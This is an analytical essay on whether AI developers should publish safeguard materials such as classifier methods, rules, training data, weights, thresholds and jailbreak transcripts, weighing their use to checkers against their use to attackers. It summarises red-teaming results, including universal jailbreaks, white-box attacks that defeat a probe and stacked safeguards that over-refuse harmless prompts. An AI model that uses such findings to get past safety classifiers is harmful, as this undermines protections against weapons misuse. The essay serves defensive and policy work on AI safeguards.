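Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI research. They argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more varies between fields, depending on factors such as whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge anyway.

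On the first factor, jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. A programmer who understands a flaw can usually remove it, but a developer who trains a classifier to recognise prompts similar to a known jailbreak can't be sure how many variants still work. However, developers of closed models can deploy fixes faster than software companies. Anthropic can replace a classifier for all of its users at once, whereas people may take months to install a software update. Open guard models don't have this advantage because each user has to download the new version.

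Publishing harmful knowledge, such as a transcript containing a usable step towards a chemical weapon, is worse still, because no later change to the classifier makes that knowledge less useful.

The second factor, whether attackers would find a jailbreak on their own, depends on how good the safeguard is. FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public material, and most of the attacks its expert assembled were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Publishing another would give attackers almost nothing they couldn't find themselves. None of FAR.AI's attacks was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so publishing one that worked would give attackers something they would otherwise struggle to find. The case for withholding attacks therefore gets stronger as safeguards improve, but developers also have a greater need for outsiders to confirm the improvement.

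Describing a method is also less risky when other labs have independently developed similar ones. OpenAI uses a two-stage system that resembles Anthropic's cascade, and Google DeepMind has worked on probes for Gemini. An attacker who had never read Anthropic's papers could guess roughly how Claude's safeguards work.

### Weighing each material

| Material | Use to a checker | Use to an attacker |
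|---|---|---|
| Method | Makes a rebuild possible | Indicates which layers an attack has to get past |
| Written rules | Show what the system should block | Show which neighbouring topics it allows |
| Training data | Reveal wrong labels and overlap with the test set | Contain harmful answers, and could train a substitute classifier |
| Weights | Allow measurements on any traffic | Allow unlimited practice in private |
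| Thresholds | Tie a published score to a particular setting | Little, without the classifier's scores |
| Attack transcripts | Allow regrading, and tests on other systems | Contain working attacks and harmful answers |

The best evidence is about publishing the method. Testers in that first bounty programme knew the architecture, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which shows that a classifier can withstand people who know how it works. It doesn't prove that the knowledge was useless to them, because the prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic and Anthropic had no comparison group of testers without the information. Publishing the method clearly helps people who want to rebuild the defence, as HaloGuard shows.

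There is less evidence about the written rules. Anthropic had already published an example of its chemical-weapons rules when it opened its public demonstration in February 2025, and four participants got answers to all eight questions. Nobody knows whether the rules helped them, but any help was probably small, because the questions already indicated what the system was supposed to block. Anthropic later published the categories for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so it evidently sees little danger in publishing rules at that level of detail. A list that named individual techniques would be riskier, because it would point attackers to the information that experts consider most important.

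The rules also affect ordinary users. Pham and colleagues warn that false positives can suppress legitimate discussion and can treat users unfairly when their language or circumstances differ from those in the training data. They recommend giving users a way to appeal. A chemistry teacher who gets a refusal can't appeal effectively without knowing whether the rules forbid the topic or the classifier made a mistake. This is a good reason to publish the rules even if no researcher ever uses them to rebuild the defence.

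The risk of releasing a classifier's training data is largely inferred. In a weapons domain, the harmful half of the data is itself dangerous, but a developer could release the harmless half and describe the rest. Checkers could then look for harmless subjects that the developer had forgotten, which would help explain false positives. They couldn't find refusals wrongly labelled as harmful, because those would be in the unreleased half. An attacker would learn more about what the classifier treats as harmless, though the published rules already outline this.

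Publishing weights greatly helps both attackers and defenders. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 prompts from an attack that had full access to the probe and could check each attempt against it. They didn't run the same attack without that access, so it isn't clear how much the access contributed to the failure. The evidence that attacks carry over between guard systems also comes from open models, and may not apply fully to Anthropic's classifiers.

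Pham and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use their model to study what it flags and what it allows, but they stress that it also helps defenders. Releasing the weights of a general moderation model seems right, because many small developers need one and most individual mistakes do limited damage. With a classifier meant to prevent help with weapons, one universal jailbreak could do serious damage, and few companies have a model dangerous enough to need the classifier. Withholding its weights is reasonable, provided that outsiders have another way to measure its errors.

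A threshold on its own is of little use to attackers or defenders. Alotaibi and Ahmed set theirs so that each safeguard would block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At that setting, one probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and 15% in another. Anyone checking a safeguard therefore needs to know which collection the developer used as well as the threshold. An attacker who has the weights would want the threshold too, but could estimate it by watching what the service blocks.

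Attack transcripts can change how readers interpret a result. On the better-protected of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two models, the same probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. The outcomes were almost identical when they gave the prompts to the model without any safeguard, because the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. A developer that reported only the share of attacks blocked could make a nearly useless classifier look effective, and nobody could tell without the prompts.

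### Two release decisions

In a 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed published their attack prompts, explaining that the measurements "cannot be reproduced or audited without them". They also released their code, the calibrated thresholds, the result for every harmful request, the grading rubric and the programs that generated the attacks.

Bin Safi released the labels, individual votes, rubrics and scripts from a study comparing graders. The 3,600 model answers the graders read are available only under restricted access, for research on evaluation. Anyone can rebuild all the tables and figures from the public files in under a minute on an ordinary processor.

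Each decision about what to publish fits what the study measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared how different safeguards respond to the same prompt, so anyone checking their results needs the prompts. Bin Safi's main claim is that graders disagree about the same answers, and the graders' labels are enough to confirm that.

The labels alone don't show which grader was right. Human annotators agreed with the reference grader's "evasive" labels only 48.7% of the time in one set and 42.5% in the other. An outsider would most want to read these disputed answers.

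Neither decision seems to make much difference to attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked two open models from 2023, which anyone can run without safeguards, and they took the harmful requests from a public benchmark. If anything in their release is useful to an attacker, it is probably the attack programs, which can produce new prompts for other models. Bin Safi took both the requests and the attack templates unchanged from published work and used them on open models. An attacker could therefore produce similar answers without access to the restricted ones. So could a checker, though random variation would make the new answers differ from the originals.

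Anthropic's transcripts are more sensitive because they concern weapons and a commercial model, but the company could follow Bin Safi's approach by publishing the score on each question for each report in a bounty programme and leaving out the text. Outsiders would still have to trust the grader, but they could see how many attacks would have counted as universal jailbreaks under a stricter or looser pass mark.

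### Partial release

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models. The tier would depend on how risky a model is and how well its developer has shown that it is safe. They note that the industry has no common standard for these decisions, so one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Their proposal is about whole AI models, but tiers suit safeguards well because a safeguard's materials are separate, and a developer can set a different level of access for each.

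Vetted access gives sensitive materials to a small number of people who agree to conditions. Its value depends on what they can see and whether they can publish their conclusions. They should also be able to test the complete system, because testing each safeguard alone could lead them to underestimate both successful attacks and false positives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards together, 57.3% of the harmful requests got through, compared with the 47.3% expected from the separate results. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 60% when adding up the prompts that each refused separately.

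The developer usually decides whom to admit, and may prefer people who are unlikely to embarrass it. An independent body could choose instead, but it would need staff who can judge both the applicants and the risk.

Delayed release works for materials that lose their value to attackers over time. Kerckhoffs considered a similar argument from some officers, who thought a cipher needed to protect military orders for only three or four hours because the orders would be out of date by then. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Transcripts can also contain both kinds of material. A jailbreak may become harmless once the developer has replaced the classifier and checked that the attack no longer works on the new one or on other companies' models. A correct answer about making a weapon stays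 dangerous, so the developer would have to remove it no matter how long it delayed release.

Delay also gives a developer time to change the record. To make any change detectable, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, rubrics and pass mark before a test starts. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string. It reveals nothing useful about the contents. When the developer later releases the file or shows it to an assessor, anyone who has it can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original.

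Developers could also test safeguards on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject. For example, a developer could write rules that forbid certain questions about baking, train a classifier to enforce them and pay people to try to break it. It could then publish everything, including the data, weights and transcripts. Mazza and Levi did something similar on a small scale with their rule about employees' locations, though without human attackers. McKenzie and colleagues used a stand-in for the system instead of the subject, building an open-source set of safeguards inspired by Anthropic's to study.

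A baking classifier would allow the first complete rerun of the method by outsiders, and would show how much its robustness varies from one training run to the next. But it would avoid some of the hardest parts of the real task, because the prompts would contain nothing for the generator to refuse and anyone who can cook could check the labels. The classifier might also look stronger or weaker than one for weapons, because models contain far more information about baking. The results would be evidence about the method, but only weak evidence about the classifiers on Claude.

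### Commercial reasons for secrecy

Developers also keep safeguards secret to protect their business. Özcan and colleagues accept competitive advantage and privacy as legitimate reasons for withholding parts of a model, but want developers to be more precise about which parts they share. A competitor could use both Astroware's proprietary training data and the Claude models behind Anthropic's classifiers.

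Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company withholds details for commercial or security reasons, since both lead to the same gaps. Anthropic, for example, hasn't published the absolute size of its training sets or the error rate of its graders against human labels, though both would be of almost no use to an attacker. The dataset size would help a competitor plan a similar system, so the reason for leaving it out could be commercial. The error rate may be missing because nobody at the company measured it.

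Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by listing what they left out and why, whether for security, privacy, competition or lack of data. A list with only that much detail would be of little use to attackers. People rebuilding a defence would know which gaps matter, and assessors would know which documents to ask for.
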